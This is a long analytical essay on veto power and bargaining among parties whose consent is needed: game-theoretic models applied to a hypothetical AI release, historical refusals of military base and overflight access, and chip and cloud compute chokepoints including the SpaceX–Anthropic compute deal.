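Here *V* is the value of the whole arrangement, *c* is what C would have without a deal, and *d* is what the others would have without one. Suppose the arrangement is worth 100 and C would have nothing without it. Suppose that developers A and B, government G and testing body T have settled their differences and negotiate with C as one party.

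| | No substitute for C | A substitute that yields 70 |
|---|---|---|
| What the others have without C | 0 | 70 |
| Gain from including C | 100 | 30 |
| C's share | 50 | 15 |
| The others' share | 50 | 85 |
| The others' result if they must first spend 60 | −10 | 25 |

The last row applies if the others must spend an unrecoverable 60 on the project before they negotiate with C. If they have no substitute for C, they expect to lose 10 and never begin, even though the project would have been worth 40 after costs. C then gets nothing, despite its strong position. If everyone agreed terms before the money was spent, they would divide the 40 and C would get 20. But C would need some way to bind itself to those terms, because it could ask for 50 again after the spending.

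The substitute helps the others even if they never use it, because having it available raises their share from 50 to 85. A ready backup supplier would therefore be worth up to 35 to them.

How much a substitute helps also depends on when the others can use it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue that an alternative affects the deal only if a bargainer would leave to take it. An equal split of the 100 would give the others 50, but they could get 70 by leaving, so they would insist on 70 and C would get 30. If the substitute yielded only 40, the others would do better to accept 50 than to leave, so C would still get 50. This rule did well in their experiment compared with the conventional method, which subtracts each side's alternative before dividing the gain.

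Muthoo's distinction between inside and outside options helps to reconcile the two figures. C's share of 15 makes sense if the others can run their tests on the substitute while they keep negotiating with C, whereas 30 makes more sense if choosing the substitute would end the talks.

C may also be able to threaten the others with losses. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended Nash's bargaining theory to include threats. Suppose C has no substitute and also hosts the developers' existing products. If C cut those products off, the others would lose 20 and C would lose 10. Using −10 and −20 in the formula as the payoffs without an agreement raises C's share from 50 to 55. The threat helps C because it would hurt the others more than C, provided they believe C would carry it out.

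### When each owner sets its own price

So far C has faced a united group. If several parties each control a necessary permission and set their own price for it, they can drive away most would-be users without any of them refusing outright.

Heller (1998), a legal scholar, called property of this kind an anticommons. In an anticommons, many owners can exclude others from a resource, so people use it too little. This is the reverse of a commons, such as an open fishery, which many people overuse because nobody can exclude the others. Heller developed the idea to explain why many Moscow shops stood empty in the 1990s while the kiosks in front of them were full of goods. *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* (Sawers 2010) disputes this example and attributes the kiosks to scarce credit, taxes, corruption and organised crime, which discouraged larger investments.

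The mechanism also operates outside the Moscow case. *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) quotes Adam Smith's remark that the Danube was of little use to Bavaria, Austria and Hungary compared with what it would be if one of them owned its whole course. The paper's own example is a car park where drivers need both a green permit and a red one, each sold by a different person.

Let *P* be the total price and *Q* the share of potential drivers who still buy both permits at that price, with *Q* = 1 − *P*. If each owner charges 0.25, half the drivers buy and each owner earns 0.125. Either owner can then increase its income to about 0.141 by alone raising its price to 0.375, but the other's income falls to about 0.094 because fewer drivers buy the permits. Each owner considers only its own lost sales when setting its price.

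With *n* owners, each chooses its price *p* to maximise *p* × (1 − *p* − the others' prices). The best choice is a price equal to 1 − *P*, which is the same as *Q*. If all *n* owners charge *Q*, the total price is *nQ*, so *Q* = 1 − *nQ* and:

*Q* = 1 ÷ (*n* + 1)

| Owners | Price each charges | Total price | Share of users who come | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
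| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 0.09 |

The owners lose as well. Four of them together earn 36 per cent less than a single owner would, although their total price is higher. They could all gain by agreeing on a joint price, but Buchanan and Yoon assume they can't. That assumption seems too pessimistic for four organisations already in the same talks. It is more plausible for permission holders who hardly deal with one another, such as licensing offices in different countries.

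In the five-party example, a foreign defender might need A's model, C's machines, G's licence and T's approval. If each of the four charged the fee that suited it best, only a fifth of the defenders who would accept free access would get it. In practice, some of what the parties demanded would be paperwork and waiting rather than money. Buchanan and Yoon think that a small variation on their model would explain much of the waste in regulatory bureaucracies. The exact formula is less reliable for these demands, because an agency earns nothing from an applicant's wasted time.

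Whether low use is a loss depends on what the permission is for. In a car park, some restriction is useful because it prevents crowding, and a single owner restricts use by the right amount. Users of a model crowd each other less if there is enough compute, so excluding even the half of users whom a single owner would keep out may be a loss. But if some of the excluded users would have attacked other people's networks, keeping them out is a benefit that the formula leaves out.

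### Why talks fail when everyone could gain

Real parties know their own reasons better than anyone else's, so they can mistake a sincere objection for an attempt to get better terms. Nash's bargaining model excludes this problem by assuming that each party knows exactly what the other wants, and so its parties always reach a deal.

Suppose T refuses to approve A's model without further tests, and its consent would be worth 50 to the others. They think T is equally likely to need extra testing worth 40 or only 5. If they offer 40, T certainly accepts and they keep 10. If they offer 5, they keep 45 but succeed only half the time, for an average of 22.5, so they offer 5. If T's objection is sincere and it does need 40, the talks fail, though any offer between 40 and 50 would have left both sides better off. The others would offer 40 only if they put the chance that T was sincere above about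 78 per cent.

T cannot solve this by insisting that it is sincere, because it would say the same if it were bluffing. It could show the other parties its test results, if it is free to share them.

Agreement tends to get harder as the group grows. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a decision that needs everyone's agreement when each party privately knows what it stands to gain or lose. As the number of parties grows, the chance that they approve a plan that is good for the group falls toward zero. Each party can exaggerate the compensation it needs, and the payments required to make honesty worthwhile eventually exceed the plan's value. This result holds even when the winners can compensate the losers, which the earlier calculations about unanimous consent did not allow. It assumes that the parties' private values are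 independent, so it applies less well to parties whose views depend on the same test results. It also concerns large groups, so five parties may well reach agreement.

The prospect of future cooperation discourages cheating, as in Maggi and Morelli's voting model. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but argues that a long future also makes states bargain harder over the terms they must settle before enforcement can begin, because an advantage written into a lasting agreement is worth more than the same advantage for a year.

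In his model, two states must choose between two deals, each of which favours one of them. Both lose something every year until one gives in. Let *x* and *y* be what the first state gets each year from its better and worse deals, with the second state getting 1 − *x* or 1 − *y*. The yearly costs of having no agreement are *c*₁ and *c*₂, and *r* is the rate at which both states discount the future. If neither gives in at once, the expected delay is:

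(*x* − *y*) ÷ (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

In an example from Fearon, winning is 20 per cent better than giving in (*x* = 1, *y* = 0 and both costs are 5). If the states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the expected delay is one year and the chance of agreement within the first year is about 63 per cent. If they discount it by 5 per cent, the expected delay doubles to two years and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to about 39 per cent. These figures describe the slowest of several possible outcomes in the model.

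By this logic, C would have more reason to hold out over a permanent testing agreement than a six-month trial. The trial would be easier to negotiate, but the parties would have less future cooperation to lose if they broke the rules. Quick consent can also be a bad sign. In the same model, a party that expects no enforcement may concede at once because it does not intend to comply.

The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals. If the parties can also choose terms in between, and they know each other's costs, standard theory predicts that they will agree immediately. When costs are private, some models predict long delays and others almost none, so Fearon claims only that some lasting agreements will stall for this reason. He cites studies of trade, arms control and economic policy in which disputes over terms seemed to matter more than fear of cheating. He acknowledges that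 this evidence is biased, because states seldom negotiate seriously unless they already think an agreement would be enforceable.

### What the demands reveal

In a version of Fearon's model where only each state knows how much it loses without an agreement, the state that loses least holds out longest. Because waiting brings losses, a long wait is believable evidence, but only of how well a party can do without a deal. A cloud provider with plenty of other customers can wait as long as one that is worried about safety. A party's demands are often better evidence of its motives than how long it waits.

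A party can ask for money, which gives it part of the other side's gain without necessarily changing the project. In 2003 the United States offered Turkey billions of dollars in aid in return for letting US troops cross Turkish territory. But a government agency usually cannot sell a licence, and a testing body that took a fee for a favourable verdict would lose its credibility, so both are more likely to ask for something else. C might want exclusivity, with all tests and all defenders' access running on its own machines. G might want priority access, such as seeing the test results a month before anyone else, or a limit on use that shuts out foreign defenders.

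These demands can reduce the agreement's total value as well as change how it is divided. Suppose that excluding foreign defenders leaves the others 30 worse off and is worth 10 to G. Both sides would do better if G dropped the demand in exchange for a payment of 20. If G refuses, either it isn't allowed to take the money or it values the exclusion more than the others thought.

It also helps to check whether meeting the demand would remove the stated objection. A testing body worried about a flaw should want the flaw fixed. Turkey's demands over Kurdish militants matched its complaint about Sweden, but the American fighter jets it also wanted had little to do with Sweden's conduct. A government can object sincerely and still use the opportunity to ask for something unrelated. The check can also mislead when the demand does match the objection. If developer B asks for A's release to wait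 for more tests, the delay may make the model safer, but it also gives B time to catch up.

### Refusal on principle

All these models assume that a party will consent if the terms are good enough. Nash made this explicit in his account of preferences, which assumes that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, there must be some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good to them as B. For a party that would reject any added risk of a catastrophe, whatever it got in return, no such gamble exists, so Nash's solution does not apply.

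A very strong objection still fits the theory if it has some limit. If T regards a release as a loss of 150 and the others would gain 100, they cannot compensate T and still come out ahead. Ending the talks without a deal is then the right result on these figures. Fearon makes a similar point about negotiations between states, that failing to reach an agreement is a good thing where there is no mutual interest in one. However, the figures cover only the negotiating parties and leave out members of the public whom the release would harm or protect, who have no share in the bargain.

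Parties that really refuse on principle also make it easier for others to bluff. Fearon reports a result by the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul that when bargainers are unsure of each other's strategies, almost any way of exchanging offers can turn into a contest over who can wait longest. If some testing bodies will never approve a certain kind of release, a body that would approve it on better terms can pretend to be one of them. The other parties may then wait for a concession that never comes, or make a generous offer to a body that would have settled for less.

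A better offer is also the wrong response when a party's stated objection is its real reason for refusing. If T will not approve any model that gives usable help with making a biological weapon, a larger budget for T won't change its answer, but removing that capability from the model might.

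## Refused bases, airspace and transit in military coalitions

A country that fights far from home usually needs access to other states' land and airspace, and any of those states can refuse. The United States has made more than a thousand documented requests for such access since 1945. Most refusals made its operations longer or more expensive, but a few stopped part or all of a planned operation.

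### How a host gives permission

*Access Granted* (Pettyjohn and Kavanagh, 2016), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, distinguishes between peacetime and contingency access. Peacetime access is a standing right to keep forces at a foreign base, under an agreement that gives the host security or payment in return. Contingency access is permission to use a host's territory or airspace for a particular operation. A host can refuse contingency access and still leave the base open. In 1986, for example, the United States had several air bases in Spain but could not use them to attack Libya. Italy and Turkey have at times insisted that foreign forces use their bases only for NATO operations.

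Aircraft also need clearance from every country they fly over. One refusal usually just lengthens the route, but several neighbouring states can close it if they all refuse. American planners intended to ignore such refusals when they sent troops to Lebanon in 1958. Austria then threatened to shoot down their aircraft, which had to go through France, Italy and either Greece or Libya instead.

In some countries, the government needs the legislature's approval to admit foreign troops, so ministers may agree to terms that legislators reject. Turkey's constitution gives the power to admit them only to parliament, and the Philippine constitution requires the senate's consent.

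Forces already at a base can act without permission, so the host's veto depends on what it can do to them afterwards. In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*. Thailand's prime minister, Kukrit Pramoj, forbade the United States to use Thai bases for a rescue, but it used them anyway, encouraged by signals from Thai generals. It recovered the ship and crew, but many Americans died. Anger in Thailand then made it much harder to negotiate a continued American presence, and the last US troops left in the summer of 1976.

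### Turkey's refusal in March 2003

The United States wanted to invade Iraq from the north as well as from Kuwait. It asked Turkey to host 62,000 troops, 255 aircraft and 65 helicopters, according to DW's *Turkish Parliament Refuses to Allow U.S. Troops In* (2003). The main ground force was the army's 4th Infantry Division. In February Turkey's parliament let American engineers start upgrading bases and ports, and ships carrying the division's equipment were soon waiting off the coast. The United States had committed money and forces before it had permission to send the troops through Turkey, which left it open to hold-up.

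Pettyjohn and Kavanagh describe a reported offer to Turkey of $6 billion in aid, $2 billion of it military and $4 billion economic. The economic aid was meant to support $24 billion in loans, and an immediate bridge loan of $8.5 billion would have covered Turkey's needs until the loans arrived. But Turkish officials feared that the war would strengthen the Kurds in Iraq and encourage separatists at home, and most of the public opposed it.

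Parliament voted on 1 March, with 264 votes in favour, 250 against and 19 abstentions. Deputies leaving the chamber at first told reporters that the motion had passed, but the constitution required a majority of the deputies present. *An Accident on the Road to U.S.-Turkish Cooperation in Iraq* (Cagaptay, 2003) points out that with 533 deputies present, the motion needed 267 votes and fell three short.

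Under this rule, unlike the Security Council's, an abstention had the same effect as a vote against the motion. If six of the 19 abstainers had left the room, 264 votes would have been a majority of the remaining 527. Turkey's refusal therefore depended on a few deputies who abstained.

The bargaining models described earlier treat each party as a single decision-maker, but in Turkey the government negotiated the terms and the deputies decided whether to accept them. The aid would have gone to the state, while the deputies had to answer to voters who opposed the war. The governing party held about two-thirds of the seats and still could not secure enough votes. *A divided government, an ideological parliament, and an insecure leader*, a study that drew on interviews with senior decision-makers, attributes the outcome to the three factors in its title.

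Turkish ministers looked for a way to hold a second vote on the troops. On 20 March, as the war began, parliament instead approved US overflights by 332 votes to 202. MEED's *Turkish parliament approves US overflight rights* (2003) noted that the approval did not cover using Turkish bases or refuelling in Turkey.

The army sent the 4th Infantry Division's equipment through the Suez Canal to Kuwait, and the division entered Iraq only in mid-April, after Baghdad had fallen. In the north, about 1,000 American paratroopers landed on 26 March and joined special forces and Kurdish fighters. They could not replace an armoured division, but the invasion did not depend on a northern front. General Richard Myers, the most senior American officer, had said after the vote that the war would be tougher without Turkey but would still happen.

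The refusal's later harm to the United States is harder to judge. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, argued in 2005 that the insurgency in Iraq would have been weaker if the division had entered from the north. Nobody can test that claim, and Rumsfeld had reason to prefer it to explanations that blamed his own planning.

Turkey lost the aid package, although Congress later approved a smaller one. It also lost influence in northern Iraq, where Kurdish forces became the Americans' main partners. This was close to what Turkey had feared from the war. In October its parliament voted by 358 to 183 to send soldiers to Iraq, and RFE/RL (2003) thought this would probably help repair relations with Washington. Iraqi leaders objected, and the soldiers never went.

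### Detours and their price

In October 1973 the United States flew weapons to Israel during its war with Egypt and Syria. Western Europe bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the Middle East and feared an Arab embargo. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh count ten European allies that denied access for the airlift. West Germany was reportedly willing to overlook shipments from American stocks on its territory, but when the press found out, it demanded that they stop.

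Portugal was less exposed because it could get oil from Angola, then its colony. Under heavy American pressure, it opened Lajes air base in the Azores but kept its mainland bases closed. The transports refuelled at Lajes and flew the length of the Mediterranean, avoiding the airspace of the countries on either side. The smaller transports could not have reached Israel without a stop, so a refusal from Portugal might have done more damage than the other ten refusals together. Arab oil producers later embargoed Portugal as well.

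Refused overflight lengthened the American air raid on Libya in April 1986. The air force planned to send F-111 bombers from Britain across France, but France and Spain refused to let them through their airspace. The aircraft instead flew around the Iberian Peninsula and through the Strait of Gibraltar, a journey of about 2,800 nautical miles each way. The mission lasted 13 hours and needed 29 tankers (aircraft that refuel others in flight), with up to 12 refuellings for each aircraft.

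The French and Spanish refusals changed only the route of the American attack, but British bases would have been much harder to replace than French airspace. Two American aircraft carriers were nearby, but their aircraft could not attack all five targets at once, and planners wanted a simultaneous attack to surprise Libya's air defences. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, agreed to the use of the bases on condition that the response was proportionate and that the Americans attacked only sites directly connected with terrorism, and these conditions shaped the target list.

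The cost of Pakistan's refusal is easier to estimate. In November 2011, American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at border posts, and Pakistan responded by closing the roads that carried NATO supplies from Karachi to Afghanistan. The alliance relied instead on longer routes through Russia and Central Asia, which it had been developing for several years. Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, put the extra cost at about $100 million a month. In the bargaining model, that is roughly what Pakistan's consent was worth to the alliance.

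Pakistan reportedly asked for as much as $5,000 a truck, about 20 times the old charge. It reopened the roads in July 2012 without a new fee, after Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, said she was sorry for the deaths. The alliance had managed without the roads for seven months by using the northern routes, which probably limited what Pakistan could charge, but the United States still had to give the apology that Pakistan had demanded from the start.

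### Two refusals during the Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Spain refused to let American aircraft use the bases at Rota and Morón for the war, and later closed its airspace to them except in emergencies. Fifteen American tankers left for France and Germany that weekend, according to an *El País* report summarised in Kurdistan24's *Spain Denies U.S. Access to Airspace and Military Bases for Iran Operations*. The United States also arranged to fly bombers from Fairford in England instead of Spain.

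The refusal was narrow. Spain still let its bases support American troops elsewhere in Europe, and its air traffic controllers still guided American bombers through the international airspace of the Strait of Gibraltar on their way to Iran. In August, *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) reported that the United States was investing in Morón even though it had been unable to use the base for the war.

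Saudi Arabia's refusal in May had a much greater effect. On Sunday 3 May President Trump announced Project Freedom, an operation to help stranded ships leave the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi Arabia then barred American aircraft from taking off from Prince Sultan Airbase or crossing its airspace in support of the operation. A call between Trump and the Saudi crown prince did not change the decision. bne IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases* (2026) cites an NBC News report, based on two American officials, that Trump halted the operation within about 36 hours of its launch.

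Trump gave a different reason, saying he had paused the operation at the request of Pakistan and other countries to see whether an agreement with Iran could be completed, according to Jewish Insider's *Saudi Arabia denied U.S. use of airbases for Project Freedom* (2026). Both accounts could be true. In July a second news organisation, the *New York Times*, also reported that the Saudi refusal had forced the halt, according to Ynet's *Saudi pressed Trump to halt naval Hormuz mission* (2026).

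The Spanish and Saudi refusals differed mainly in geography. Spain is thousands of kilometres from Iran, and tankers and long-range bombers could use airfields in France or England about as well. Protecting ships in a strait, however, requires fighters overhead for hours at a time, with tankers close by. i24NEWS's *Trump forced to halt ‘Project Freedom’* reported that these aircraft could not get into position without Saudi bases or airspace. Kuwait also imposed restrictions, which removed another nearby alternative.

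Timing made the shortage worse. In 2003 the United States had nearly three weeks between the Turkish vote and the start of the war, and had Kuwait as a base. Project Freedom was already under way when the United States lost access, and the ships needed protection immediately. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had lifted their restrictions by 8 May, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried in Bernama's *Saudi Arabia, Kuwait Lift Restrictions On Us Military Access To Bases, Airspace* (2026). A refusal of only a few days interrupted the operation, whereas Pakistan's seven-month closure did not stop the war in Afghanistan.

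Saudi Arabia also took a risk by refusing, because it relies on American weapons to defend itself against Iran. The White House threatened to withhold missile interceptors, according to another *Wall Street Journal* report described in The Jerusalem Post's *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom*. It is unclear how much that threat influenced the Saudi decision to restore access.

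### How often hosts refuse

Famous refusals are a poor guide to how often hosts refuse, so Pettyjohn and Kavanagh compiled a data set of 1,126 formal American requests for access in 402 operations between 1945 and 2013. They started with air force histories, checked them against lists of US military operations, and added press reports and other published sources for recent years. They left out routine exercises and invasions of the country concerned. They counted each decision separately if a host changed its mind during an operation, so Greece appears three times for the 1958 operation in Lebanon.

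Hosts granted 1,014 of the requests (90 per cent), restricted 57 and denied 55. The share of operations affected could be higher than 10 per cent, because each operation involved 2.8 requests on average. If each request independently had a 90 per cent chance of being granted, up to about a quarter of operations would have met at least one restriction or denial. But refusals cluster, as they did in 1973, so the true share was probably lower.

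The type of operation mattered a great deal:

| Type of operation | Requests | Granted | Restricted | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited punitive strikes | 33 | 18 | 4 | 11 |
| Major combat operations | 124 | 96 | 18 | 10 |
| All types | 1,126 | 1,014 | 57 | 55 |

Hosts refused access for small strikes more often than for wars. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh argue that this is because a limited strike angers its target but leaves it able to retaliate against the countries that helped. Their case studies support this explanation, although 33 requests are a small sample. States next to the target and states in the Middle East were also less likely than others to give unrestricted access.

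Countries with a large permanent base were no more likely to consent than countries without one. Those with a base granted 487 requests and those without granted 527, with little difference in refusals. But hosts with permanent bases were nearly twice as likely to let combat forces operate from their territory.

The political relationship was a better guide to whether a host would grant access. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh call hosts "enduring partners" if their political and military elites broadly agree that the American presence serves their country. These partners gave unrestricted access 97 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for "transactional" hosts, which mainly want payment. Countries with no American presence approved 91 per cent of requests. They advise the United States to avoid transactional hosts where it can, but the link between transactional relationships and refusal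 was not statistically significant.

The main weakness of the data is that they include only formal requests. In 1964 the State Department stopped the air force from asking to use a base in Libya for a hostage rescue in the Congo, partly because it feared that asking would harm negotiations over the base itself. Spain's refusal in 2026 included a similar case. American officials asked informally about stationing bombers there and, after Spain said no, never made a formal request, according to Spanish government sources cited by *El País*. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found such cases in the archives but did not think they were widespread. They accept that leaving them out makes the 90 per cent figure somewhat too high.

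Their categories would have supported conflicting predictions about Spain in 2026. They classed Spain as an enduring partner, but the operation was a war in the Middle East, where the United States had more trouble getting access. A host's past reliability may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will grant access for something it has reason to oppose.

### The host's reasons

The simplest reason for refusing is sovereignty. A base agreement lets foreign forces operate from a host's territory, but it does not oblige the host to join their wars. Spain's foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, said Spain would not let its bases be used for anything outside its agreement with the United States or in conflict with the UN Charter (Geo News, *US jets leave Spanish bases after Madrid refuses their use for attacks*, 2026). Hosts also resent surprises. Saudi leaders were reportedly angry that Trump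 had announced Project Freedom on social media, though the White House said it had notified its allies in advance.

The host may also be the easiest target for retaliation. After the 1986 raid, Libya fired two missiles at an American coastguard station on the Italian island of Lampedusa, although the United States had not asked Italy for help. The attack suggests that refusing to support a single operation may not protect a country that already has foreign forces on its soil. Iran launched missiles at the United Arab Emirates during Project Freedom. *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War* (Turse, 2026) reported that by October 2026 American outposts from Jordan to Kuwait to the United Kingdom were increasingly vulnerable to attack.

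The visiting country can sometimes reduce this danger. In early 1999 the United States moved air-defence units from Germany to Turkey, partly to reassure Turkey about hosting the aircraft that patrolled northern Iraq. During the Kosovo war that year, Bulgaria and Macedonia asked NATO to guarantee their security before they would help, and even then they did not allow attacks from their territory.

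A host country that doubts an operation is legal may wait for outside approval before granting access. In 2011 Italy at first let American forces use a base in Sicily only for humanitarian flights and evacuations from Libya. It opened several bases for combat after the UN Security Council authorised force. Spain told American officials in 2026 that it could not take part without a mandate from a body such as the UN, NATO or the European Union. Britain also refused at first to let its bases be used, then allowed their use for collective self-defence.

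If a host will accept only a Security Council mandate, any permanent member can close the host's bases by vetoing it. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found that formal authorisation by an international organisation did not predict access in their data, perhaps because such authorisation was rare. In their case studies, access depended on whether the host could defend the operation as legitimate. The Kosovo war had no Security Council mandate, yet Italy and Greece kept their bases open despite strong opposition at home, in part because it was a NATO operation. All 19 NATO members initially had to approve each target. American commanders complained that this slowed the bombing, but it reassured governments that they would have some control over what aircraft did after leaving their bases.

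## Chip suppliers and cloud providers that can withdraw computing power

Most AI developers train and run their models on machines owned by other companies, which can withdraw access. A developer may sign only a cloud contract, but that contract depends on earlier decisions by manufacturers and governments, some of whom could have refused.

### From the chip factory to the cloud contract

Chip factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and their maker often needs an export licence to deliver them abroad. The finished chips may also need a licence if the data centre is in another country. When chips are scarce, the supplier also decides whose order to fill first. In 2023 Nvidia reportedly gave large early deliveries of its H100 chip to CoreWeave, a small cloud company it had invested in. A developer at the back of the queue may lose months even if the supplier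 never refuses its order.

Using several kinds of chip reduces the risk that one supplier can cut off an AI developer's computing power. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It spent years building software that assigns work among them, so no single chip designer can stop it from running its models. But all four designers rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their most advanced chips, so switching between them would not help if TSMC stopped production.

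The cloud contract adds acceptable-use terms, which list what customers may not do, and clauses that let the provider suspend or terminate service, sometimes quickly. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended the social network Parler for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler had about a day's notice and was offline for about a month. It argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, partly because other terms allowed immediate suspension. A developer that reads only the termination clause may therefore overestimate how much warning it would get.

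### The chokepoint effect

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how governments use such dependence. They argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut adversaries off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. They distinguish this from the panopticon effect, in which the state uses the hub to gather information.

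One example of a chokepoint is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system most international banks use for payments. In 2012, after heavy American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. In 2018 it again suspended several Iranian banks because of renewed American sanctions, although the European Union now opposed them. SWIFT acted both times despite being reluctant to lose customers.

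The theory adds to the earlier tests for a veto by recognising that one party may control the resource while another decides to refuse it. Farrell and Newman also require the state to have suitable institutions, such as an agency that can issue and enforce licences. Chipmaking equipment and AI chips both seem to meet these conditions, but the effect has been stronger for some products than for others.

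### Dutch machines and American chips

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chipmakers use to make their most advanced chips. It has never delivered one to China. The Dutch government let an export licence for a Chinese customer lapse in 2019, after the United States lobbied against the sale.

Controls on ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines came later than those on its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which gave Chinese buyers more time to prepare. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the more advanced DUV models in September 2023, and ASML could still ship some of them until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML attributed much of the rise to older orders, but Chinese factories still had more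 machines when the controls tightened. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without EUV machines.

Washington can also restrict some Dutch machines directly because they contain American technology. In October 2023 it extended its licensing to two older ASML models. The Netherlands introduced a licence requirement for the same models in September 2024, so ASML could apply to its own government instead. Replacing the American parts would have removed Washington's veto, but ASML would still have needed Dutch permission.

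The chokepoint has also given China a reason to develop its own machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced working chips. This suggests that the Dutch veto over EUV had worked for more than six years but may not last indefinitely.

American policy on finished chips has changed more often. The United States began requiring licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers. In April 2025 the government also required a licence for one of these, the H20. It agreed in July to let sales resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in exchange for export licences. Critics pointed out that American law forbids charging fees for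 export licence applications.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider exports of the more powerful H200 to China case by case. The chips first had to pass through the United States for independent testing, where they were subject to a new 25 per cent tariff. Chinese customs officers then reportedly told importers that the H200 was not allowed in, although Beijing later approved some purchases. A Chinese developer that wanted the chip therefore needed permission from both governments.

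China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking machines. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for many foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the new rules after President Trump met President Xi that month, and the United States suspended a recent extension of its own export controls. Farrell and Newman's theory explains well how each side could hurt the other, but it needs something like Nash's account of threats to explain why both gave way.

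These controls have not kept Chinese companies from developing strong AI models, such as Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3. It is hard to know how much better the model would have been without the controls, since Chinese developers have also used stockpiled chips, domestic chips and data centres abroad. Restricting new equipment seems to work better for slowing a competitor than for stopping a particular model.

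### What SpaceX and Anthropic agreed

A cloud provider can act faster, because it can withdraw machines that a developer is already using. The rocket company SpaceX gained that power over Anthropic in 2026. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had planned for 10 times annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter, and it had to limit customers' usage. SpaceX had spare computing power because it had bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February, and xAI's Grok models did not use all the capacity of its data centres in Memphis.

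SpaceX and Anthropic announced a deal in May 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026, for access to about 325,000 Nvidia chips at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. After the first three months, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

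Three months plus the 90-day notice period is about the six months that Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described on 28 May. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the compute back if compute became very scarce, according to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* (2026). He also promised a "reasonable off-ramp", which the notice period partly provides.

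By October the deal was much larger. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December 2026. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029. Neither company can cancel the agreements during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After each period ends, either company can end that agreement on 90 days' notice.

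The prospectus gives the months but not the days, so the earliest exit dates are uncertain. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts them in early April and at the end of May 2027, while *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (Infobae, 2026) puts them at the end of April and the end of June.

| Date | Right to give notice | Who could press whom |
|---|---|---|
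| May to about August 2026 | Neither company | Each needed the deal: Anthropic was short of compute, and SpaceX was about to sell shares |
| From about August 2026, under the June terms | Either, with an exit by early November | SpaceX could threaten to take back scarce chips, and Anthropic could threaten to take away revenue |
| Late October 2026 to January 2027, under the October terms | Neither company | Threats can concern only what happens in 2027 |
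| From January 2027 | Either, for the first agreement | Each can put part of the deal at risk |
| From March 2027 | Either, for both agreements | Each can put the whole deal at risk |

### Who depends on whom

SpaceX has denied that it depends on Anthropic. Companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends, and in May the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements. SpaceX replied that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity because compute was scarce, and that a 90-day exit was inconsistent with substantial dependence. SpaceX had an incentive to argue this, but compute was in fact scarce.

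The argument has become harder to defend as the payments have grown. SpaceX received 19.5 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and 34.5 per cent in the third, from a customer it calls only Customer B. Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly half of SpaceX's total revenue if its other revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of about $9.5 billion.

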